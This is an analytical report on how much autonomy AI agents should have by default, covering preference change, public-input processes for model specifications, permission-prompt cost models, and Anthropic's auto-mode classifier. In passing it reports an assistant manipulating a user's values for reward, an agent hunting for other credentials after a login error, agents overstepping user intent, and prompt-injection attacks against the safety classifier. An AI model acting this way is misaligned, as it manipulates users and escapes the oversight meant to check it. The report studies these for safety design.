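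The best protection is for developers to ask real people to reflect, and then to accept the result. Before setting a default because it thinks users would endorse it, a developer should write down what it expects informed users to say and what answer would prove it wrong. Individual users should also be able to reject the developer's conclusion. If a woman has read about the risks, thought about them for a week and still wants her agent to handle all her letters, the developer has no better evidence of what she would endorse on reflection. Overruling her would be a kind of paternalism that even soft paternalists reject.

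### When using AI changes people's values

Asking people to reflect is less reliable if the agent has already changed the values they reflect with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She sincerely approves of this outcome, though it would have horrified her at the start.

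A similar change could happen with permission prompts. Suppose a user values having no agent at 0 a day. At first, she values a day with an agent that asks permission at 1 and a day with an agent that acts alone at −2. After one day with the agent that acts alone, she stops caring about being asked, and from then on she values a day with that agent at 2 and a day with the agent that asks at −1. Which agent is better for her over ten days depends on which of her values count.

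| Values used to judge all ten days | Agent that asks | Agent that acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 10 | −20 |
| Those she has on each day | 10 | 16 |
| Those she has at the end | 10 | 20 |

The total of 16 comes from one day at −2 followed by nine days at 2. If asked at the end, she will say the agent was right to act alone, and most studies of regret and satisfaction ask people at the end. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging everything by people's final values places no limit on how an AI system may influence them.

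Her starting values aren't obviously better. She may have stopped caring because she learned that the agent was reliable, in which case most people would trust her later view. She may also have just got used to it, and the numbers would be the same. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, changing the story but not the mathematics can make the same influence seem welcome or sinister.

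Choosing one idealised set of values and sticking to it doesn't fully solve the problem either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his ambition would push him into a life he would then want to leave.

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious test that avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later values. An agent's behaviour π passes if

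EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π₀) for every θ

Here θ is any set of values that the person could come to have, EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total value judged by those values, and π₀ is doing nothing. In the example above, the agent that acts alone fails because it scores −20 by the user's starting values. The agent that asks also fails, because it would score −10 over ten days by her later values. An agent that acts alone only when she can undo the result, and asks about everything else, might be worth 0.5 a day by both sets of values, so it would score 5 over the ten days and pass. Carroll and colleagues caution that the test can be too strict, and in some of their examples only doing nothing passes.

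Assigning the starting setting at random shows how many people simply keep a default. It can also show how much a product shapes the approval its developer measures. After three months, the developer would give the same facts to users who started with frequent prompts and users who started with few, then ask which arrangement they would endorse. If each group endorsed whatever it had been using, their approval would be partly a product of the setting and couldn't justify it. If both groups preferred the same arrangement, the developer could be more confident in their approval.

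Working out once what people would endorse on reflection wouldn't be enough. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training captures people's preferences at one time, and the model keeps following them as its users change. *Constructive Alignment* goes further and argues that developers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. That aim is sensible, but developers would still need a rule for whether a person's earlier or later self has to endorse the change.

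### Agreeing on norms for the AI's role

These difficulties have led some researchers to look for a standard other than the user's preferences, whether actual or idealised. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They think that developers already do something like this without saying so. When a company pays people to compare a model's replies, it asks them which reply is more helpful or less harmful, so they judge what makes a good reply from an assistant rather than report what they want for themselves.

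For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest starting from what makes a good assistant:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that what she wanted in one setting applies in another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps her to make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.
- It respects her deeper values as well as her immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them.
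- It takes other people's interests into account and may refuse to harm them.

Under this approach, a developer would ask what an assistant in this role may do without checking, instead of trying to work out the answer from each user's clicks. A human bookkeeper for a household pays the regular bills, checks with the client before paying someone new, and doesn't take out a loan in the client's name. If people agreed on the same norms for an agent doing this job, 500 quick approvals of electricity bills would not entitle it to pay a stranger. The norms could also require an agent to show its user an email before sending it to someone the user has never written to, which would have spared the students their regret.

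Preferences would still matter within the role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* separates learning how to assist people from learning what each of them wants, and a good assistant needs both. The client would decide which bills count as regular and how large a payment the agent may make. She could also give it wider powers, just as clients sometimes let a bookkeeper sign for them, if the norms let her waive her own protection. She couldn't waive a norm that protects the people who receive her emails and bookings.

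However, norms from human jobs may not suit software. A bookkeeper who checks with a client about every new supplier might ask twice a month, but an agent that runs a small business's purchasing might ask forty times a day, and the client would soon stop reading the questions. A human assistant can also explain herself, lose her job or end up in court, which is partly why people trust her with so much. The people negotiating the norms would therefore need evidence about how agents fail and how much attention users can give them.

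People might also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that disagreement matters little when an AI system affects almost no one but its user, because each person can have an agent that works in her own way. Where a system could seriously harm others, they hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. They also suggest using norms that people *would* agree on if they negotiated. This saves time, but as with the designer in the wedding speech example, someone has to guess what people would think, and checking the guess requires holding the discussion.

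## Gathering public input for a model's specification

Negotiating norms for AI agents with the people they affect requires recruiting some of those people, asking them questions and turning their answers into rules. Developers have tried at least three ways of gathering this input. In 2023, members of the public voted on principles for Anthropic. In 2025, another group ranked sample responses for OpenAI, and later that year a third group discussed AI agents at a forum supported by six companies. Only the forum dealt directly with AI autonomy, and it was meant to inform the companies rather than draft rules for them.

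### Voting on principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered about 1,000 people to draft a constitution for an AI model, as Siu (2025) recounts in *Let the Public Govern AI*. The participants, all from the United States, voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. The organisers removed duplicates, kept the statements that people with otherwise different opinions supported, and edited them into principles. Anthropic then trained one model on this public constitution and another on principles that its own staff had chosen. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

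Participants could add their own statements, including on subjects the organisers hadn't thought of. But people can vote for the same statement and disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone might support "AI should respect people's choices", including a woman who wants her agent to ask before every payment and a man who finds such questions insulting.

The organisers decided how to word the principles, and Anthropic decided what to do with them. In 2024 it added one, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its staff led the writing of the much longer constitution of January 2026. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) looked for steps towards public participation in this way of training models and found only the 2023 exercise.

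### Ranking sample responses

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process that started from examples instead of principles.

1. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 sample requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people reasonably disagree. For each request they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. They also scored criteria that the researchers had written and added some of their own.
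2. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.
3. Researchers looked for cases where people and the model disagreed, and turned the disagreements into proposals for new wording.
4. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt.

Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average. If agreement means putting a pair of responses in the same order, a random ranking would score 50%, and 80% is slightly less than five of the six pairs that four responses make. The figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI points out that the ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so it may have filled gaps in the text with what people tend to like.

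Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about speech, namely political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated method, an AI model suggested new wording, and the ranking model was used to test whether that wording brought its rankings closer to people's. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and drafted a change, then used a model to check whether participants' written explanations supported it. The researcher noticed something the automated method had missed, that participants would value a response that picked up indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read every response once many more people take part.

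The automated method is also somewhat circular, because the same model both finds the disagreement and evaluates the fix. Wording that changes GPT-5's rankings might not change another model's rankings or a human reader's understanding of the rule.

The internal reviewers weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the rankings couldn't show. A proposal was less likely to succeed if it affected the Spec's highest-level rules. OpenAI lists public feedback as only one of its reasons for changing the Spec, along with problems that its staff notice, changes in its policies, and new products.

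One change OpenAI adopted concerned political content. The earlier text allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party, and keeps the ban on exploiting people's characteristics. The Model Spec of October 27, 2025 still had this wording.

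OpenAI turned down or postponed two proposals that many participants supported. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that one would have allowed more political content tailored to individuals and the other erotica for consenting adults.

An example in the Model Spec helps explain the disagreement over tailored content. A 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. A reply tailored to his life might well rank first, since he asked for it. But someone ranking four replies to one father has little reason to think of OpenAI's point that if the model complied, anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

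OpenAI put off the proposal on erotica to do more research and product work first. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. The Model Spec published eight days after her article still barred erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts. OpenAI's notes on the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to either rule. Altman's announcement would be hard to credit to the participants in any case, because many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec in 2024.

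None of this settled how autonomous an agent should be. The closest subject was a rule against overstepping, or doing more than the user asked, and participants largely agreed with the ranking model about it. But overstepping can do more harm when an agent spends money than when a chatbot rewrites a paragraph nobody asked it to change. The September 2025 update that included improvements from the public process also added a rule that agents must act within an agreed scope, but OpenAI attributes that rule to the release of its ChatGPT agent and related research.

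### Discussing agents before answering

A deliberative poll measures what people think after they have learned about a subject and discussed it. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, then give participants balanced briefing materials on the options and their trade-offs. Participants discuss the options in small groups, put questions to experts and answer the survey again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* argues that this produces more considered feedback than a "knee-jerk reaction", because people have to face the complexity of an issue.

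The lab used this method in November 2025 for a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal were industry partners. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics from two Indian institutions and outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions.

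Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as needing approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about its norms instead of making assumptions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

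The finding about approval is more useful to a developer than knowing only that people prefer agents that ask, because it shows a condition on which people would accept more AI autonomy. Someone who would refuse an agent with full access to her bank account might accept one that could prepare a transfer but not send it. If the developer later removed the approval step because people always pressed "yes", it would remove one of the things that had made the agent acceptable. But approval was only one example of a safeguard, and some participants might have been just as happy with another.

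Stanford's and Meta's summaries of these results give no percentages. A developer would need to know how many people changed their minds during the forum, and how many would still reject a medical agent that always asked for approval. If 5% would still reject it, requiring approval would nearly solve the problem, but if 45% would, many people would want no such agent at all.

An earlier forum that the lab ran with Meta suggests that discussion can bring people's views closer together. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who hadn't used chatbots were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. Gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed after deliberation, and both groups changed their views. They may have learned from each other or softened their views out of politeness to strangers. Asking them again in private a few months later would help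 distinguish between these explanations.

The forum on agents left each company to interpret the findings and decide what to do with them. Neither summary names a product or a rule that changed as a result. Siu, the lab's associate director, said a second forum would follow later in 2026, with more companies and a broader range of subjects.

### What kind of preference each process collects

Suppose a developer wanted to know whether an agent should ask before paying a new supplier. The answer would depend partly on the process the developer used.

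| Process | How it might put the question | Kind of preference | What the answer would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on principles | Agree or disagree: "An AI agent should ask before it spends money." | Stated, about a general rule | Which payments people have in mind, and how many interruptions they would accept |
| Ranking responses | Rank four records of an agent handling the same invoice. | Between stated and revealed | What it is like to answer the fortieth request of the day |
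| Deliberative poll | Read about errors and delays, discuss them, then answer. | Stated, after some informed thought | Whether people would read the requests once they used the agent |

The deliberative poll comes closest to measuring reflective endorsement because participants have time, information and a chance to hear from people who disagree. But an afternoon of discussion doesn't give them the experience of using an agent for a month, and a participant may sincerely endorse checking an agent's work regularly and then not keep it up.

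Ranking responses falls between stating a preference and revealing one through choice. Participants react to particular responses, as they would in a real choice, so their rankings can reflect things they would never mention in a survey. But someone who ranks a cautious reply above a bold one doesn't have to act on either, and OpenAI's participants hadn't even written the requests.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how far people's ratings of particular responses match what they say they value. It used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and safety. They then talked with chatbots and rated up to four responses to each opening message from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

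Length had the strongest link with participants' ratings, although nobody had asked them how long they liked answers to be. Among responses to the same message, each additional standard deviation of length (a measure of the typical variation) went with a rating 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings went with ratings about two points higher, and refusals and disclaimers with ratings about two points lower. These figures are adjusted for which model wrote the response and for the other features Chen and colleagues measured, but they can't show that length itself caused the higher ratings, because longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted to know.

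People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that other participants had judged strong in that quality. But when Chen and colleagues measured the same qualities by simple features of the text, such as the number of warnings for safety, the average link with people's priorities was close to zero. A developer who measured "safety" in a way that didn't match what people meant by it could therefore wrongly conclude that people don't know what they want.

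These results make it harder to derive rules from rankings. If participants preferred a long, neatly formatted response that was also bolder about politics, a researcher might read the ranking as support for bolder political content. Participants' written explanations would only partly help. In PRISM, people's reasons followed the qualities they perceived much more closely than the measurable features of the text, and they perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, so a participant swayed by length could honestly write that the response was "more informative".

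When the model is an agent, researchers should keep the length and style of the sample records the same and vary only what the agent does without asking. They should also show some participants a full day of the agent's requests for permission, because a single request is rarely a nuisance.

### "By default" and "if requested"

PRISM also contains answers in people's own words. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, imagined giving an AI model principles to follow in every task. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the answers and found that people distinguish between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request. One participant wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested". Another wrote that the model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Others gave rules without exceptions, for instance that the model should never recommend anything illegal.

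A single comparison between two responses can't distinguish a strict rule from a default that the user can override. Suppose Ana thinks an agent should never send an email before she has seen it, while Ben thinks it should show him the email unless he has told it not to bother. Both compare two responses to the request "Write to my landlord about the leak", one in which the agent sends the email at once and one in which it shows a draft. Ana and Ben both prefer the draft, so the data contain the same answer from each of them.

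Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that binary comparisons can't capture such preferences. That is true of comparisons collected without this distinction in mind, but researchers could design a second comparison to reveal it. If the request became "Write to my landlord about the leak and send it when it's ready", Ana would still prefer the agent that drafted the email, but Ben would now prefer the one that sent it. Doing this for every rule would take many comparisons, and it would often be quicker to ask people directly. The second comparison also wouldn't show who should be able to lift the default. Ben might accept his own instruction but not his teenage son's or an employer's.

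The distinction matters because a model specification has to set how firmly each rule binds. Under the OpenAI Model Spec, context alone can override a guideline, only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, and nothing a user or developer writes can override a root-level rule. A ranking may show that people like a behaviour, but not which of these levels it belongs at. Putting Ana's rule at the root level would frustrate Ben, while making it a guideline might let the agent guess from Ana's hurried tone that she didn't need to see the email.

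The evidence has limits. The question asked people how the model should behave in different contexts, which probably encouraged conditions such as "unless asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people made the distinction. The participants were also thinking about conversation, and actions can call for more care. The student who told OpenClaw to send his email then wished that something had stopped it, so even a requested action may need a final check.

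### Who takes part and who chooses the questions

All three processes left out most of the world. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The forum covered two countries, and the public constitution covered one. Recruiting more people from the same places would not solve this. A random sample of 503 people already estimates a percentage to within about four points, but only for the population it was drawn from. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that how much oversight people ask for often depends on whether their society trusts institutions or technology more. Results from India and the United States may therefore be a poor guide to what Germans or Kenyans want.

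A limited sample can still be better than what a company would otherwise use. Siu points out that a small group usually sets the rules for AI behaviour in private. A company's logs cover more people than any forum, but they include only people who already use the product, while a representative sample also includes people who have never tried an agent. The organisers should still avoid presenting the answers as the wishes of humanity.

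The sponsor's choice of questions can do more damage, because it affects every answer. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample requests it selected shaped the feedback. According to Meta, its forum's guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will offer agents. A participant could ask for safeguards, but someone who thought no company should sell a medical agent yet would have found the questions harder to answer. Commenting on the Collective Intelligence Project's announcement, one reader wrote that users already distrust the organisations the project was working with.

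Outside review of the briefing materials partly addresses this concern. Reviewers can correct a biased account of a trade-off, though they may have less influence over which trade-offs come up. Letting participants add questions, as voters on the public constitution could add statements, addresses that more directly. A company could also let an independent organiser set the whole agenda and agree to pay regardless of the results.

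### Averaging over disagreement

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. This makes sense for a first attempt, but a rule may matter most for the people who disagree. In PRISM, about 15% of people mentioned how human-like a model should be. Of those, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. People can also seem to agree while meaning different things. Truthfulness was the most popular request by far, at 49%, but some people meant that a model should follow expert consensus and others that it should state unpopular views. People who ask for "control" over an agent could similarly want different things, such as permission prompts or an undo button.

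Average rankings can hide disagreement even when everyone understands the options. Suppose 100 people rank three settings for when an agent asks before making a payment. Forty put "always ask" first, "ask above £50" second and "never ask" last. Another forty have the opposite order. The remaining twenty put "ask above £50" first, then "always ask", then "never ask". The £50 limit has the best average position, 1.8, compared with 2.0 for always asking and 2.2 for never asking, although only 20 people rank it first.

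Because nobody ranks it last, the limit is still a reasonable default as long as users can easily change it. The software probably shouldn't try to infer the right setting from a few ratings. Chen and colleagues found that people do differ in stable ways, but with about six conversations per person, the most useful personal information improved predictions of their rankings by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general.

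Separate settings can't resolve disagreements about rules that protect other people. If the public is evenly split on whether an agent may phone a restaurant without saying that it is an AI, the agent must still either tell the restaurant's staff or not. The organisers should then report the split and the reasons on each side, and whoever makes the decision should take responsibility for it instead of calling it the public's view.

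### Who has the last word

None of these processes could require a company to do anything. Siu, who runs such forums, argues that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create institutions that give the public a regular role. A company that can ignore inconvenient answers may also gain a reputation for listening without giving up any power.

The case of tailored political content shows why a binding vote isn't an obvious improvement. Participants considered one request at a time, while OpenAI feared large-scale manipulation that no single request would reveal. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants ranked erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. If the rankings had been binding, OpenAI would have had to adopt rules whose main risks participants had never considered.

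However, a company that overrules people because they haven't considered a risk can tell them about the risk and ask again. OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, and it accepts that its interpretation may not match what they meant. In earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people, it asked participants to review proposed rules as well as examples of model behaviour, so a second round seems feasible. OpenAI could promise beforehand to hold one, to publish every proposal with the reason for its decision, and to let an outside body check what it publishes. It has already published the data from the first round, so other researchers can test whether its proposals follow from what people wrote.

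A second round would be especially useful for AI autonomy, because the public will probably say at first that agents should ask for permission. The developer could reply with evidence that people catch fewer dangerous commands after fifty permission prompts. Some participants might then prefer a spending limit, an automatic check or a guaranteed refund to constant requests. Others might still want to be asked, and the developer would know that they had heard its best argument against constant requests.

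## Setting an AI agent's default autonomy and checking it

A developer can learn from surveys, logs and public forums what people value, but it still has to choose settings before the product goes on sale. It could do so in five steps:

1. Sort the agent's possible actions by who would bear the harm if one went wrong and whether anyone could undo it.
2. Fix the limits that no user may lift.
3. Choose a default for every other action: go ahead, go ahead and report, or ask first.
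4. Decide which defaults users may change, and how easily.
5. Plan how to find out whether the defaults are wrong.

### Sorting actions and fixing limits

Suppose a wedding photographer runs her office with an AI agent that can read her files, delete old ones, write to clients and pay suppliers.

| Who bears the harm | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The photographer | The agent renames her folders. It goes ahead and keeps a log. | The agent deletes her only copy of her receipts. It asks first, unless she has told it not to. |
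| Her clients | The agent moves an appointment. It goes ahead within set hours and tells the client. | The agent posts a client's private photos on a public site. It never does this without the client's consent. |

A developer can often make an agent's action reversible instead of having the agent ask first. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the agent can delete most files without asking. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) gives a similar example. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe him from newsletters and delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to show him the list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. However, a recycle bin helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. If the photographer first looks for her receipts when she files her tax return, 30 days may be too short.

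According to Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files freely because neither action changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those edits with version-control software. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web access, goes to the automatic classifier.

Reading can still lead to harm, depending on what the agent does next. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials it could use, which the classifier is designed to block. An agent should therefore read freely only if something checks what it does with the information.

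Fixed limits belong mainly in the bottom right of the table, because the photographer can't waive protection on her clients' behalf. A limit that protects only her would be paternalistic and need its own justification.

Limits also differ in whom they bind. Claude Code's ban on sending secrets to an outside site applies to the agent only in auto mode and doesn't stop the user from sending them. An organisation can add rules that apply even when a staff member asks for an exception. The photographer's agent could have the first kind of limit. It would refuse to publish a client's photos without consent, but she could still post them by hand, and that would be her decision.

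### Deciding which actions merit a prompt

For the remaining actions, the developer can use the earlier condition for when a prompt is worth reviewing, *p* × *L* × *d* + *v* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *L* the loss, *d* the chance that the user catches it, *v* the value she places on deciding, and *c* the burden of reviewing.

Suppose a review costs $0.33 (20 seconds at $60 an hour) and *v* is zero for now. For *d*, the developer can use the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped a planted dangerous command, which was about 0.17 early in a session and 0.05 after 50 or more prompts. The values of *p* and *L* below are illustrative.

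| Action | *p* | *L* | Gain from a prompt early on | Gain late | Worth $0.33? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 0.0001 | $50 | $0.00085 | $0.00025 | Never |
| Deleting files | 0.001 | $2,000 | $0.34 | $0.10 | Only while the user is fresh |
| Making a payment | 0.01 | $1,000 | $1.70 | $0.50 | Always |

A prompt before reading a file would be a waste even if the user caught every harmful case, because it would save only half a cent on average. A prompt before deleting files is barely worthwhile when she is fresh and stops being worthwhile later in the day. A prompt before making a payment is worthwhile all day.

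Each prompt is more useful when the agent asks less often. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions a day in mixed order: 90 file reads, 8 deletions and 2 payments. For simplicity, assume the photographer catches 17% of harmful actions in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that.

- If the agent asks about everything, reviewing costs her $33 and prevents about $4 of expected loss.
- If it asks only about deletions and payments, reviewing costs her $3.30 and prevents about $6.

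With a tenth of the prompts, she prevents 50% more loss because she reviews every deletion and payment while she is still attentive. This assumes that the prompts cause the decline in attention. If some of the decline arose because careless people click faster, the benefit would be smaller.

A positive *v* changes some of the answers. If she values deciding about a deletion at 25 cents, the late gain rises from $0.10 to $0.35 and the prompt is worthwhile all day. The same 25 cents wouldn't justify a prompt before reading a file. A value above 33 cents would justify a prompt before every action, but few people are likely to value deciding which folder their agent opens that highly.

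People probably care more about messages sent in their name. If an email to a client has a one in 100 chance of causing a $20 loss, preventing that loss is worth about three cents at most, so a prompt makes sense only if the photographer values approving the email at 30 cents or more. The students who objected when an agent emailed their professor may well have valued approval that much, but a developer who counted only losses would never have asked for it. Users get this value only if they actually make the decision, so someone who clicks "yes" without reading gains neither protection nor control.

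A developer should measure reading time and catch rates in the same people, because the testers who caught few commands probably didn't spend 20 seconds on each. A two-second glance costs only about three cents. At that cost, a prompt before a deletion would be worthwhile even late in the day, though a prompt before reading a file still wouldn't. *L* must also include other people's losses, even if the user would ignore them. If a deletion could destroy a couple's only wedding photos and the loss were $10,000, the gain from prompting late in the day would be $0.50, enough to justify the prompt.

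### Letting users change the default

Where only the user would be harmed and the loss is small, she should be able to change the default at once, giving the agent more or less autonomy. For large or permanent losses, the developer can ask her to confirm that she understands the risk. She should also be able to set different rules for different actions, so that she can turn off prompts about folders without also turning off prompts about payments.

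Past approvals shouldn't change the photographer's settings without her knowledge. Claude Code's classifier is meant to follow what the user has authorised. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. Anthropic found that when the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action, it has usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent, for example by treating approval of one action as permission for a similar one. The photographer's agent would make this mistake if it took her approval of a £40 print order as permission to order a £900 album.

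### Anthropic's change of default

On October 22, 2026, about two months after making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the next week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations.

Anthropic argued that users were approving prompts out of habit, that the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than they did, and that the agent could work for longer without interruptions. Users were also turning off prompts on their own. The share with a rule letting shell commands run without approval was growing by about one percentage point a week. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because the prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off every check. Since mid-May, the classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's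 sessions.

Users kept much of their control. They can still choose to approve actions manually, and their narrower permission rules still apply in auto mode. Auto mode suspends their broadest rules, which apply again when the user leaves it. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic based its case for dropping the prompts largely on revealed preference, since people approved nearly everything and avoided being asked. But it kept the aim of their stated preference, which was to stop harmful actions, and dropped the method people tend to name, which was to ask them. If it had relied on behaviour alone, it would have honoured the broad rules and removed the checks. Whether users would endorse this on reflection is still open, because the announcement gives no evidence of what they said when they knew the trade-off.

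The classifier also makes prompts less worthwhile. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, people stopped only 6 that the classifier would have let through. If people did equally well elsewhere, adding a prompt to the classifier would prevent about 0.57% of the expected loss. For the payment in the table, that is six cents, well below the cost of reviewing it. A prompt would be worth its cost only if *p* × *L* were above about $58, as with a one in 1,000 chance of losing $100,000. This fits Anthropic's advice to review the most serious changes personally.

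However, a prompt lets the photographer reject a payment because of personal taste, which is a reason to keep some payment prompts even when the automatic check is very good at spotting fraud.

### How strong the evidence for auto mode is

Anthropic tested auto mode against the average user, and its evidence for that comparison is good. It concedes in its engineering account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers. In the earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40, of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

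Anthropic's announcement compares auto mode with a system that asks about many routine commands, but not with a promising alternative, a classifier that also asks about the few most serious actions each day. The low catch rate after 50 prompts is a poor guide to how well people would do with three prompts.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each had caused and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

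These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode causes more harm overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto ones. Then 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto sessions would be seriously harmful, even though the auto percentage is lower. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen different modes for different work.

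Outside companies ran two further tests. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attacks ten times each, hiding malicious instructions in material the agent reads. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so auto mode had few attacks left to stop. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped Anthropic find attacks that fooled the classifier, then tested the improved version partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of all the attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Both tests are useful evidence about resistance to attack, but neither compared auto mode with a person's review.

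Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because longer runs make its models more useful to customers. It also designed, ran or arranged all the tests. It published some unflattering figures and stopped charging users on several plans for the classifier's extra computing. Still, an independent body should be able to repeat the comparison with manual review before other developers rely on it.

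The October extension needs its own evidence because the published data cover only Claude Code. A programmer can usually recover an earlier version of a file, but someone whose agent messages a client can't unsend the message. People may also care more about approving a personal message than a shell command. Anthropic says it used its test findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that doesn't show how much control people want over other kinds of work.

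### OpenAI's rules for agents

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec relies more on an agreement at the start of a task. In one example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant summarizes what it plans to book, states a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks whether to go ahead. If the user agrees, that one approval covers the flights, hotel and transport.

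This is probably a better use of the user's attention than a prompt for each booking, because she decides while she is fresh and the question is about what she wants. Claude Code's users engage with such questions, since they reject plans far more often than individual commands.

Once the user has agreed to a scope, OpenAI requires the assistant to stay within it and ask before going further, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the assistant stops until someone renews the scope, and any agents it delegates to must follow the same scope. Some high-risk activities, such as hacking or acquiring resources, always need explicit authorisation.

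An agreed scope can be a poor safeguard if it is too loose. The agent could spend $3,900 of the traveller's budget on a hotel she dislikes without breaking the agreement. A tighter hotel budget would help prevent this. The traveller might also approve the summary out of habit if she sees one for every small errand, so it would help to reserve summaries for large tasks.

The October 29, 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the model more room for judgement. OpenAI wants its models to handle situations their instructions don't cover while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section explains how the model should use conversations and memories to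 understand what people want.

In the 2025 version, neither users nor developers could override an agent's duty to control side effects, such as spending money, deleting files or sending emails. Mowshowitz points out that this duty is now at the user level, so an explicit instruction can override it. He regrets the change, though he also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

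The change is reasonable when a user accepts a risk to her own files, but less reasonable when the side effects affect someone else. If the photographer tells her agent to clear old files and not to worry about backups, she may be risking her clients' photos as well as her own receipts. A rule that treated these two cases differently would fit the harm principle better than one setting for all side effects.

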